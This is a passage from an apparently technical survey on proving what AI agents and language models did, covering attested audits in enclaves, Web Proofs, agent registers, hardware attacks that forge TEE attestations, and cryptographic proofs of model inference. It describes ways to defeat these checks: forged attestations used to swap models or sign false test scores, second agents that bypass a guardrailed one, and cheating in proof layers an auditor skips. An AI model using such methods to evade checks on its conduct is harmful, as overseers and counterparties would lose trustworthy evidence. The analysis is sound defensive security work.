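If the policy lies in the weights of a language model, an auditor can't read it from source code and has to test the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs safety benchmarks in an enclave so that the weights can stay secret. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other operations, including training, fine-tuning and answering prompts. It runs the operation on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, both in confidential mode, and attests to hashes of the inputs and outputs. The buyer could show that a model with a certain hash accepted none of 1,000 test offers above 70, and later that a model with the same hash answered the seller.

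Training data is often too large for the enclave's memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk where the host could change it. The training program reads the records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. PAL\*M instead turns each record and its position into a number and multiplies these numbers modulo a large prime. For example, modulo 23, records that give 3, 5 and 7 have the product 13 in whatever order the program reads them. If the host replaces the second record with one that gives 8, the product becomes 7. Because each number also depends on the record's position, the check also detects a host swapping two records.

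Most of the added time comes from hashing. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights take up 15 gigabytes, hashing took about 27 seconds and producing the attestation took less than one. Answering a single prompt took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5. In a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the weights only once, and the total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13%. Fine-tuning took at most about 2% longer. Computing simple statistics on a large collection of text took 74% longer, because it involved little work besides hashing each record. All these comparisons are with the same machine already running in confidential mode, so they don't include the time the enclave itself adds.

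Chantasantitam and colleagues report that the overhead for common operations is below 11%. They divide the added time by the total time rather than by the original time, which gives a lower percentage. Even by this measure, two of their results for common operations are slightly above 11%.

If the buyer's model made no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen offers, its error rate on similar offers is probably below 0.3%. But the seller chooses his own words, and he will look for an offer unlike any in the test.

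### When the model runs on somebody else's computer

Most agents call a language model through another company's API. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the wrapper and OpenClaw ran inside the enclave, but GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard ran outside it. The attestation therefore certified the program that sent the requests and handled the replies, but not the models that generated those replies.

Grigor and colleagues' VET framework deals with this by giving each part of an agent its own proof. A public document lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one, and the document's hash serves as the agent's identity. For every decision, the host supplies a record of the steps with a proof for each. A verifier accepts the decision only if all the proofs are valid and the steps are consistent with each other. Grigor and colleagues prove that a false record can pass only if somebody forges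 at least one of the proofs, so the record is as reliable as its weakest proof.

For a remote model, the host has to prove that a reply came from the company's server. One option is to send the request through an enclave that forwards it and attests to the reply. The program in the enclave can read everything, including the host's secret prompts and the key to its account. This doesn't matter if the data is public, as market prices are.

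The other option is a Web Proof, in which the host and an independent notary together carry out the client's side of a secure web connection. Neither can complete it alone, and only the host can read the messages. With an ordinary connection, the host's record wouldn't convince anyone else, because the host has the session's keys and could have written the replies itself. At the end of a Web Proof session, the notary signs a cryptographic commitment to the conversation, and the host can then disclose the parts that matter and hide the rest. The company that runs the model doesn't have to change anything.

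Grigor and colleagues measured both options with short, fixed-size messages:

| Model | Direct call | Through an enclave | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

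They describe the slowdown from Web Proofs as typically less than threefold, which holds for the first message. By the 32nd message, the slowdown was more than threefold for four of the five models and nearly eightfold for the smallest. It grows because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. Summarizing older messages would reduce it.

They also built VeriTrade, an agent that trades digital assets and publishes a record with each trade. It fetches prices and forecasts through an enclave. Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the trading decisions, and the agent uses Web Proofs for those calls. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 when they sent the calls through the enclave too, but they chose the slower method to keep the prompts secret. Someone who broke the enclave could still give the model false prices, and every proof of the model's reply would still be valid.

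VET also assumes that the company behind the interface is honest. A Web Proof shows that the company's server sent a reply labeled with a certain model's name, but not that this model produced it. If the company updates the model without changing its name, the laptop buyer's agent may start accepting different offers while its published identity stays the same.

### A public register of agents

A seller who meets an unfamiliar agent needs somewhere to look up its hash, its audits and who vouches for them. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and related blockchains, defines separate public registers for agents' identities, feedback and validations. A validation is a third party's claim to have checked an agent or its work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) explains that a validation can point to the validator's identity and to a deposit or credential that backs it. An attested audit could be recorded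 as a validation. The register shows who made a claim, but putting the claim on a blockchain doesn't make it accurate, as Allen and colleagues point out.

*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey updated since the launch, dates the standard's arrival on Ethereum's main network to 29 January 2026. By 13 May, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the identity registers on three networks held about 173,000 agents:

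| Network | Registered agents | With a valid registration file |
|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,000 | 83.3% |
| Base | 51,000 | 26.9% |
| Ethereum | 32,000 | 29.3% |

Only about 98,000 of the entries, or 57%, had a valid file describing the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), which found many registrations but little activity, and found that the better evidence was concentrated in a small group of agents. These are counts of identities, and an agent can have a valid file even if no one has validated what it does.

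Anyone can register, and an identity is a token that its owner can sell. A buyer could take over an agent's good record and run a different program under its name. *Web3 x AI Agents* also found single wallets that had registered many agents, and many wallets with one agent each in a pattern that suggests people were collecting free tokens. Because one person can hold many identities, the register can't show that an attested agent is the only one acting for its principal.

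### A second agent without an attestation

An attestation covers only the messages that carry it. The developer of the Telegram bot still owns the account, so he can type an answer himself. Users can ignore any answer without an attestation, and they have good reason to, because the guardrail is meant to protect them.

The laptop seller has the opposite interest. He will sell to an unknown account that pays more than the attested agent would, so something else has to stop the buyer from bypassing her agent.

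One way is to give the enclave sole control of the means of payment. The attested program generates an account's key inside the enclave and never releases it, so the seller can verify from the attestation that only this program can spend the account's money. The arrangement also works well for unique things, such as a domain name. If a seller's agent holds the only key that can transfer the name, no other agent can sell it.

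Money is harder to restrict because the buyer may have more elsewhere. If she can raise only 60 outside the enclave, she can't pay more than 70 without her attested agent, so the limit holds. If she can raise 85, a seller who knows this can ask for 85. An attestation can show him how much is in the enclave's account, but not that she has no other account.

Alternatively, she can leave a deposit of D, which she forfeits if somebody proves that she bought the laptop another way. If the probability of this is q, buying secretly at a price of p gains her 100 − p − qD on average. She will therefore pay up to 100 − qD, and the limit of 70 holds only if

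qD ≥ 30.

If she is certain to be caught, a deposit of 30 is enough. If she would be caught only one time in ten, she has to deposit 300, three times what the laptop is worth to her. A deposit of less than 30 still helps. If she deposits 20 and is certain to be caught, the seller can ask no more than 80.

The difficulty is that someone has to discover that the second account is hers. The seller won't investigate after a profitable sale unless he stands to receive the deposit, but then he has a reason to stage a purchase through a friend and blame her. The contract that holds the deposit therefore needs evidence of who owned the account, which a register open to everyone doesn't provide.

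A second agent can also be a genuine copy of the first. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show how many enclaves are running it. If a guardrail limits spending to 1,000 a day, a principal with two attested copies and two accounts can spend 2,000 while both copies follow the rule. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to a shared account, or each principal must be allowed to register only one key.

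Keys and deposits also differ in what happens when the policy is wrong. If only the enclave holds the key, the buyer can't step in when a bug makes her agent overpay, and she may lose the money if the machine fails and the program has no backup of the key. Allen and colleagues warn more generally about autonomous agents that hold their own funds and that nobody can shut down. A contract that returns the money to her after a deadline would limit these risks. With a deposit, she can always break the policy and pay the penalty. That helps if the policy was wrong, but it also lets her break the policy whenever she would gain more than the penalty.

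Sole control of a key is most useful to people who care about one account. Clients of a fund run by an agent like VeriTrade want to know that only the published agent can trade with their money. If an enclave held the only key to the fund's wallet, they could be sure of that, whatever other accounts the manager had. But a manager who learned of the fund's orders in advance could still trade ahead of them with his own money.

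## A forged attestation and the parties who could use one

Anyone who can forge a chip's attestations can claim that any program is running in a genuine enclave. Users who check the claim find a valid signature, the right measurement and a fresh nonce. Since September 2025, researchers have published several ways to forge attestations, some with equipment that costs less than $1,000. One team tried its forgery on a copy of BuilderNet, a system that Ethereum traders use because they don't want to trust whoever handles their orders.

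### Blocks built in enclaves

Block builders choose and arrange the transactions in each new Ethereum block. A builder who reads an order before it runs, such as the agent's order to buy a token at up to 70, can trade ahead of it. BuilderNet lets several operators run the same open-source builder, each in its own TEE. When it launched, two parties were building 90% of Ethereum's blocks. Its first operators were Flashbots and Beaverbuild, which already ran their own builders, and Nethermind. The server rental company OpenMetal puts BuilderNet's share at roughly 30% of blocks.

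A trader uses the system as follows:

1. He builds the software from its source, or relies on someone who has, and compares the result with the measurements that BuilderNet publishes for each release.
2. Each node creates an encryption key inside its enclave and keeps the private part there.
3. The trader checks the node's attestation and sends it his orders in encrypted form.
4. The nodes share the orders they receive and build blocks from them.
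5. When a node's block wins, BuilderNet works out how much each order added to the block's value and pays refunds accordingly.

To measure what an order added, the software calculates the best block it could have built without that order. If the block is worth 10 with the order and 7 without it, the order added 3.

The trader relies on the attestation to show that the operator can't read his orders and that the software applies the refund rule. All the nodes use Intel TDX, which, like AMD's SEV-SNP, isolates a whole virtual machine.

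### A key from a fully updated server

*Poster* summarizes TEE.fail, an attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in October 2025 and presented in full at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted the key that Intel's attestations depend on. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The servers were fully updated and had Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate".

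The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain with TEEs. The team behind the attack forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard check accepted it at the highest level.

A BuilderNet instance in the laboratory accepted a forged attestation. Chuang and colleagues concluded that a malicious operator could extract the system's secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. Flashbots replied that the attack does not affect the live system, because operators need permission to join and must use approved clouds, where they can't touch the hardware. Nodes must also connect from listed internet addresses.

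Both accounts can be right, because the team showed what an operator could do with physical possession of the machine, and Flashbots says none of its operators has that. But a trader who wants protection from TEE.fail depends on Flashbots' list of approved clouds, since he can't tell from an attestation alone who holds the machine.

The attack matters for language models too, because they usually run on GPUs. An Nvidia GPU in confidential mode signs its own attestation, but Nvidia's system relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU as its trust anchor, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. With a forged Intel attestation, Chuang and colleagues could present a GPU attestation from another computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running a language-model service without TEE protection, and they didn't have to break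 the GPU.

A developer who did the same could read his users' prompts, or swap the model he had promised for a cheaper one. Chantasantitam and colleagues also produced their attested test results on an Intel processor paired with an Nvidia GPU. Whoever holds that machine could sign high scores for a model he never tested.

### Other ways to forge a report

TEE.fail followed two attacks on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. The first, WireTap, also cost less than $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes. The researchers who found it used it to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data private, and received the secret that the network uses to derive its keys. They advised such networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes.

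*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a smaller device that an attacker can install in minutes. It works at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier attacks on current DDR5 memory had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The device costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker needs control of the server's software as well as brief physical access.

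| Attack | Access | Products affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Physical | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Forged attestations |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | DDR4 servers, including third-generation Xeon | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 EPYC | Forged Intel attestations; signing keys taken from a protected AMD machine |
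| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (May 2026) | Software | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Forged AMD attestations |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Physical and software | Intel TDX and server SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Forged TDX attestations; more limited effects on AMD |

SGX is Intel's older design, which isolates a single application. The Intel generations in the table come from Intel (2025).

The two attacks from May 2026 work together and require no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used them on EPYC Milan, the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP. These chips derive the signing key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a built-in secret, in simplified terms 245 times for version 10 and 246 times for version 9. Version 10 can therefore compute version 9's value by hashing once more, but version 9 can't compute version 10's because the hash can't be reversed.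 This is supposed to stop old firmware with a known flaw from passing as new firmware.

Shen and Qin extracted the secret itself, from which they could compute the key for every firmware version. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, a 2021 fix made the first of the two attacks impossible on up-to-date firmware. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second needed no action because it depends on the first. This reply doesn't help a remote user, because the machine's operator chooses which firmware to install. She can take the secret under an old version and then sign reports that claim the newest one. Most of the remedies that Shen and Qin propose would change the chip's design, so they wouldn't protect processors already in use. A cautious user should refuse attestations from this generation of processors.

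Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* describes Mior, another software attack on AMD's EPYC servers. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server can use Mior to change a protected machine's memory and fake its signed report.

Vendors can repair many software flaws. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) discussed four newly published problems with Intel's technology. Two concerned software that Flashbots doesn't use, and Intel had fixes for the other two before it published the problems. But a software update can't stop TEE.fail, because Intel can't change how these processors encrypt memory after it has made them.

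### What the chip makers promise

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel had already taken the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and said TEE.fail didn't change it. Both companies repeated this position for DDRop.

The position makes sense for the customer they had in mind, a company that rents a server and fears the cloud's software or its other tenants. The cloud provider has guards and locked doors, and it loses business if someone gets past them. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications instead use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine.

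An agent's principal may well be the person the enclave is supposed to restrain, as when the laptop buyer keeps the enclave in her office. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, makes the same argument about treaties that would limit AI development. The governments and companies under inspection would hold the chips, so physical attacks would be among the easiest ways to cheat. She adds that anyone who controls a chip maker's keys could produce valid attestation reports without owning a chip.

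### When forging pays

Suppose several companies regularly buy laptops in sealed-bid auctions, and the winner pays its own bid. The auction program runs in an enclave on a machine that belongs to one of the bidders. That company values a laptop at $100 and would normally bid $75. With a forged attestation, it can run an altered program that reveals the other bids, while its rivals see the measurement they expect. If the highest rival bid is $60, the company bids $61 and saves $14.

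Let G be her gain per auction, n the number of auctions and C the cost of the attack. Let q be the probability that the fraud comes to light and L what she would lose if it did. Forging pays if

nG > C + qL.

She pays for the equipment once, since she can sign any number of false statements with one stolen key. If there is no risk of discovery, she is in profit after 72 auctions with equipment that costs $1,000, or after 15 with equipment that costs $200.

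Over 1,000 auctions she would gain $14,000. If the chance of discovery is 0.5%, her rivals could deter her only with a penalty of at least $2.6 million, which is unrealistic for bidders competing for $100 laptops. The chance of discovery may well be this low, because nothing in a forged attestation shows that it is forged. Her rivals could at most notice how often she wins by 1, and she can hide this pattern by sometimes bidding a little more.

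Now suppose a cloud company holds the machine. It doesn't want the laptops, so it would have to sell the bids to someone who does, for at most $14,000. Its expected penalty is $37.5 million, using the chance of discovery and the $7.5 billion loss that Stephenson and colleagues assumed in their bound for inventions. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) relies on this difference when it treats the data centre as a disinterested third party with a reputation to lose.

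The comparison is less favourable if the company can steal from many customers at once, as providers that guard several inventions can. It fails if the cloud belongs to a group that sells laptops.

A technician's incentives differ from his employer's because he doesn't own the business. The bidder could offer him much of her $14,000 for fifteen minutes with the server. Guards, cameras and colleagues make him more likely to be caught. If being caught would cost him $500,000 in future earnings, a 3% chance of it is an expected loss of $15,000, which is more than the most she could offer.

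*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also considers governments. A cloud company that obeys a secret legal order may lose nothing, because its customers never hear about it. According to the survey, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The survey presents the idea that such a demand could reach a chip maker's keys as speculation.

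### Proving where the machine stands

If a neutral host is much safer, the other parties need to know that the enclave is in the host's building. An ordinary attestation from Intel or AMD doesn't include the enclave's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related attack that requires no forged signature. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine while the user checked the attestation of a legitimate one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected products include the system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

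Rezabek and colleagues add a second signature. Many servers contain a trusted platform module, a security chip that records what the machine loaded at startup. The cloud company certifies this chip, and the processor's maker certifies the enclave. The user asks for a report from each and accepts them only if their measurements match and show that both came from the same physical machine. This stops a cheater from combining a report from her own server with one from a rented server. Rezabek and colleagues prove in a formal model that the method works even if the host's software is malicious, and they built it on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's chips don't yet record enough about what a machine loads after launch to support the method.

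Some cloud providers already sign such statements. Amazon signs the attestations for its Nitro Enclaves, so users of Jin and colleagues' Telegram bot could see that the guardrail ran on Amazon's hardware. Microsoft certifies that a confidential machine runs in Azure. When the Ritual employee wrote the survey, Google gave no such evidence for its Intel and AMD machines, though it was reportedly working on a way to do so. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own server and get an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's cloud.

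A signature from the cloud still leaves some doubt. On Azure, the processor measures a layer of Microsoft's own software, and that layer reports what the customer's system has loaded. Microsoft has published the source, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version was built from it. Flashbots acknowledges that the TEE.fail paper mentions forging this kind of Azure certificate, but says BuilderNet is safe because it also checks internet addresses.

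A group of blockchain projects runs a registry, also called Proof of Cloud, for which people visit data centres and confirm that particular processors are there. According to the survey, this was the only part in operation. It scales poorly because someone has to check every processor, and there was no public register that other programs could search.

Intel has specified a "Platform Ownership Endorsement" that would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a certain machine. The statement names an identifier that changes if someone resets the machine, so a reset invalidates old statements. When the survey appeared, the tools weren't available and AMD had announced nothing similar. With such statements, a seller could accept an enclave at a small hosting company he trusts, instead of having to choose among three large American companies.

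All these methods leave the machine with a cloud company whose staff control the hypervisor. They help against a bidder who would physically tamper with the hardware, but they don't stop the company's administrators from using a software attack such as Mior.

Every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already screened its operators or started to do so. This is a serious limit for markets in which unknown agents are supposed to join by showing only an attestation.

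### Several chips, revoked keys and new memory

The laptop buyer could run her policy in three enclaves with different chips, and the seller could honour an answer only if all three agree. If each enclave has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1%. But copying secrets to more enclaves makes a leak more likely. If each of the three enclaves holds the sealed bids of an auction, the chance that at least one leaks them is 27%. Splitting the bids among the enclaves avoids this, but the enclaves then need multiparty computation to find the winner, which is slower.

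The chips may also fail together. DDRop affects both Intel and AMD, and a buyer who owns all three machines can attack each in turn. It therefore matters more that the machines have different owners than that they use different chips. For a treaty between rival states, Gloria Z doubts that anyone would accept chips whose makers are all headquartered in one country.

A chip maker can revoke the certificate of a stolen key only if it knows which key was stolen. The thief has no reason to announce the theft, and her forgeries look genuine. Revoking the certificates of all vulnerable chips would also shut out honest owners, because TEE.fail affects nearly all the server TEEs on the market. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing individual processors that are in places known to be secure and giving secrets only to those processors. This protects users from a key stolen elsewhere, but they also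 have to trust the owner of each list.

AMD's new Zen 5 processors stop some software attacks by hiding a protected machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues still took signing keys from a protected machine on one of these processors, because their equipment doesn't go through the hypervisor.

Intel's older consumer chips protected memory more strongly, but only up to 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. Varying the scrambled text would hinder TEE.fail but not DDRop, which makes the processor read old data as if it were new. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, whose owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing. A chip that resists both attacks would have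 to check that its data is current quickly enough for a large server.

Flashbots has started a project to build enclaves that stay secure even if an attacker holds them. In one design, the chip would regenerate its signing key from tiny variations in its silicon instead of storing it. An attacker who probed those variations would probably destroy them. The survey describes this part alone as a four-year programme. Flashbots is also following a proposal to run enclaves on satellites, where the bidder can't reach them.

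## Proving that a language model produced the bid

Tapping a memory bus doesn't help anyone forge a zero-knowledge proof. These proofs take little computation when the agent is a short rule like "accept any offer at or below 70". They take much more for a language model, which performs billions of multiplications for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. In 2024, a leading system needed more than 13 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. By 2026, a single graphics card could prove a run twice as long, by a 32-billion-parameter model, in about a minute and a half.

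A buyer who rents a model through another company's API can't make these proofs herself, because she has neither the weights nor the intermediate results. She has to either run a model whose weights she holds or persuade the company to supply the proofs.

### One right answer

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves that a model with specific committed weights, following specific rules for choosing tokens, gives exactly the stated reply to a given prompt. If the weights are public, the seller should compute the commitment from them himself rather than take it from the buyer, who could give him the commitment to a different model.

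The statement also includes the rule for when the model has to stop. Without this rule, the buyer could cut a reply short and prove the part she kept. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, she could turn a bid of 95 into a bid of 9.

A proof needs a single right answer, and language models don't normally give one. They use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so two honest servers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows. Floating-point arithmetic is also slow to prove because proof systems work with whole numbers. According to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026), imitating it inside a proof could make the proof more than 1,200 times slower.

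Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and prescribes the result of every rounding. Suppose the model has to divide 77 by 8 and round to the nearest whole number. The buyer supplies the quotient 10 and the remainder 1 and proves that

77 + 4 = 8 × 10 + 1.

Adding 4, half of 8, turns rounding down into rounding to the nearest whole number. She must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 7, or she could claim a quotient of 9 with a remainder of 9. A wrong quotient can still pass if the numbers are too large for the proof system's prime. Modulo 23, a quotient of 1 with a remainder of 4 passes because it gives 12, which differs from 81 by three times 23. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and Solberg proves that the numbers in its equations always stay small enough to prevent this.

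The whole-number model behaves slightly differently from the original. The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had the same likeliest next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The whole-number version scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%. A buyer who has tested her agent's bargaining with the ordinary model should test it again with the version whose output she will prove.

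### Checking the multiplications

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The seller could check a multiplication by repeating it, but he would need the weights and nearly as much computing power as the buyer. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets him check the result with a few random questions.

Suppose two weights are 3 and 5 and the model multiplies them by the inputs 2 and 4. The result is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The line 3 + 2t passes through both weights, at t = 0 and t = 1, and the line 2 + 2t passes through both inputs. Their product is

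g(t) = (3 + 2t)(2 + 2t) = 6 + 10t + 4t².

The buyer sends the three coefficients of g. The seller checks that g(0) + g(1) is 6 + 20, or 26. He then picks a random t, say 7, and checks that g(7), or 272, equals the product of the two lines' values at 7, 17 × 16. If the buyer claims a result of 27, she has to send a different quadratic to pass the first check, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t. When t can take an enormous number of values, the seller will almost certainly pick one where the second check fails.

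With longer lists, each round of questions halves the size of the problem, so a list of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. At the end, the seller needs only one number calculated from the whole list of weights, and the buyer can prove that this number agrees with her commitment. To check an entire matrix product, the seller first uses random numbers to combine all its entries into a single sum.

The buyer can also produce this proof efficiently. Multiplying a 1,000 × 5,120 matrix by a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix takes about 26 billion multiplications. Once she has the result, the work of proving it grows only with the number of entries in the two matrices, about 31 million.

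### Looking up everything else

Some steps, such as exponentials, are neither sums nor products. For these, the whole-number model uses public tables that list the correct output for every input, and the buyer proves that each input-output pair she used appears in the matching table.

Suppose each pair is packed into a single number, the table contains 2, 5 and 7, and the run used 5, 5 and 2. The buyer states how often she used each entry, and the seller picks a random Z and checks that

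1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) + 0/(Z − 7).

The left side comes from the run and the right side from the table. If the run had used 6, which isn't in the table, no term on the right could match 1/(Z − 6).

A prover could cheat here too, because modulo 23, twenty-three uses of 6 add up to zero and drop out of the equation. The number of lookups must therefore stay below the prime. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens makes about 108 billion lookups, roughly fifty times its prime, so the system divides them into 103 groups and checks each group separately.

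Yoon and her colleagues tested whether coarser tables and smaller numbers would speed this up. They tried many combinations on nine language models and found that the savings were often smaller than expected. Coarse intermediate values reduced accuracy more than coarse weights did. In several large models, a single table, used to bring each layer's values to a common scale, caused much of the loss, and making that table finer restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

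### From thirteen minutes to a minute and a half

Solberg compares systems by the time they take per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), because larger models and longer texts take more work. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, he counts only the parameters used.

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
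|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.2 billion in use | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 0.48 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 0.75 |

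The figures are consistent with the times and sizes beside them, but the systems don't prove the same thing. Unlike Sable, zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights. Sable also ran on a newer chip with 3.5 times as many cores as the A100, so better methods account for only part of its lead over zkLLM.

For each request, Anthropic's FlashProve normally proves only that one token was the model's most likely continuation of the previous 1,024 tokens. That suits a bargaining agent that answers "yes" or "no". In a batch of 24 requests, each answer takes about 9 seconds of computing, but the other party waits nearly four minutes for the batch to finish. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random choices and still accepts a shortened reply as complete.

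*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs with hashes, so that many machines can work at once. The proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes in total for a 12-layer model, and can hide both the weights and the prompt from whoever checks the proofs. But proving is far slower than in the table. On an ordinary processor, one complete layer with a width of 128 took 94 seconds. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and a width of 768, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers. The 68 seconds appear to include one-time set-up work by the prover. Without it, the total would be about 6 minutes, still much longer than the 22 seconds Solberg cites for another system, zkGPT, on the same model.

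For a quick estimate of what a bid would cost, suppose the buyer's agent has 32 billion parameters, and its prompt and reply come to 1,000 tokens. At 0.6 picoseconds per parameter and token, the proof takes

32,000,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.6 picoseconds = 19 seconds.

The estimate of 19 seconds is probably too low for a single bid. In Solberg's measurements, a proof for one text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds, and a proof for four such texts took 161 seconds longer, or about 54 seconds per additional text. About 39 of the 92.5 seconds therefore seem to be fixed overhead. A text of 1,000 tokens would then take about 52 seconds, which costs 3.6 cents at Solberg's GPU price of $2.50 an hour. The 19 seconds are realistic only as one bid's share of a large batch. Solberg tested nothing shorter than 4,096 tokens, so both the 19 and the 52 seconds are extrapolations.

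At that price, a buyer of laptops could afford to prove every bid. The proofs would take too long to produce during an online advertising auction, although bidders could supply them afterwards.

### What the seller would see

Sable proofs are not zero-knowledge, which matters more to the buyer than their cost. The seller needs the complete prompt to check a proof, so if the prompt states what the laptop is worth to the buyer, he learns that too. She should send the proof to an auditor who has no stake in the price. Combining several buyers' bids in one proof creates the same problem, because whoever checks it has to see all their prompts.

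Each proof also reveals a small random part of the weights. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the entire model. This does no harm if the weights are already public, but a company with a secret model would need something like FlashProve.

The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Solberg plans to replace it with a second, much smaller proof that the first one passes all its checks. The second proof could also hide the prompt and the weights. So far he has built only the part that proves hash computations.

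### Checking a few random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is faster but doesn't give certainty. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run with a tree of hashes and reveals only a few of them, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

A neural network calculates each value from several values in the layer before it. The check works backwards:

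1. The seller picks one of the model's final values at random.
2. The buyer reveals that value and all the values that feed into it, with evidence that they match her commitment.
3. The seller uses the published weights to check the calculation.
4. He picks one of the values that fed into it and repeats the check, until he reaches the prompt.

Checking isolated values would be less effective than checking a path. Anchuri and colleagues found that when the final output is wrong, the discrepancies tend to appear only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always crosses the later layers and ends at the prompt, which the buyer can't change.

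The method relies on the observation that two neural networks with very different outputs must also differ internally. The formal guarantee covers only a prover who substitutes a model that behaves very differently from the promised one. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, several ways of forging the intermediate values all failed to evade detection, but someone might still invent one that succeeds.

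A dishonest bidder may want to change only a single number. Replacing a large model with a smaller one disturbs values throughout the network, but changing a bid from 75 to 61 might require altering only a few of the final scores. Llama-2 scores each of 32,000 possible tokens, so a path that starts at a random score would seldom touch the few that matter. The seller should therefore start some paths at the scores that decided the bid. The method also reveals intermediate values, so it isn't zero-knowledge, although Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to make it so.

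Checking only some layers of a NanoZK proof has a similar weakness. Wang proposes ranking the layers by how much damage errors in them do, so that an auditor with limited time can check the most sensitive layers first. However, a prover who knows the ranking can cheat in a layer that the auditor will skip. Wang warns that full soundness requires checking every layer.

### How much risk a cheat would accept

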